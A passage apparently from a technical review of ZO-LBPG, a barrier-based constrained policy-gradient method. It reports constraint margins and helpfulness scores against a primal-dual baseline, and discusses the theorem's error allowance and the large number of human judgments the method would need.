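| Artificial problem, low noise | 66.6% | −0.118 | +0.052 |
| Artificial problem, high noise | 68.9% | −0.179 | +0.048 |
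| Language model | 43.5% | −0.51 | +0.025 |

None of ZO-LBPG's policies broke a limit, although the margins for the language model are estimates. ZO-LBPG raised the language model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the primal-dual method reached 2.94.

These results support the barrier but don't test the theorem directly. The low-noise experiment used 2,048 trajectories per round. With that many, the theorem's allowance for error in the margin would be at least 0.5, even if each round had a 5% chance of failure. The smallest margin at the start was only 0.26, so the experiment must have used a smaller allowance.

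The method also needs a lot of human feedback. Halving the permitted loss of reward multiplies the leading term in the number of judgments by 256. The language-model experiment trained only eight parameters, but each run of 300 rounds would require about 157 million judgments, far more than a developer could collect from people.

The barrier is worthwhile mainly when trial policies act on real people. In the language-model experiment, the primal-dual policies within the limit had an average helpfulness of 2.86, still higher than ZO-LBPG's 2.74. If only simulated users see the responses, a developer could therefore get a more helpful policy by letting training cross the limit and testing the policy before release.
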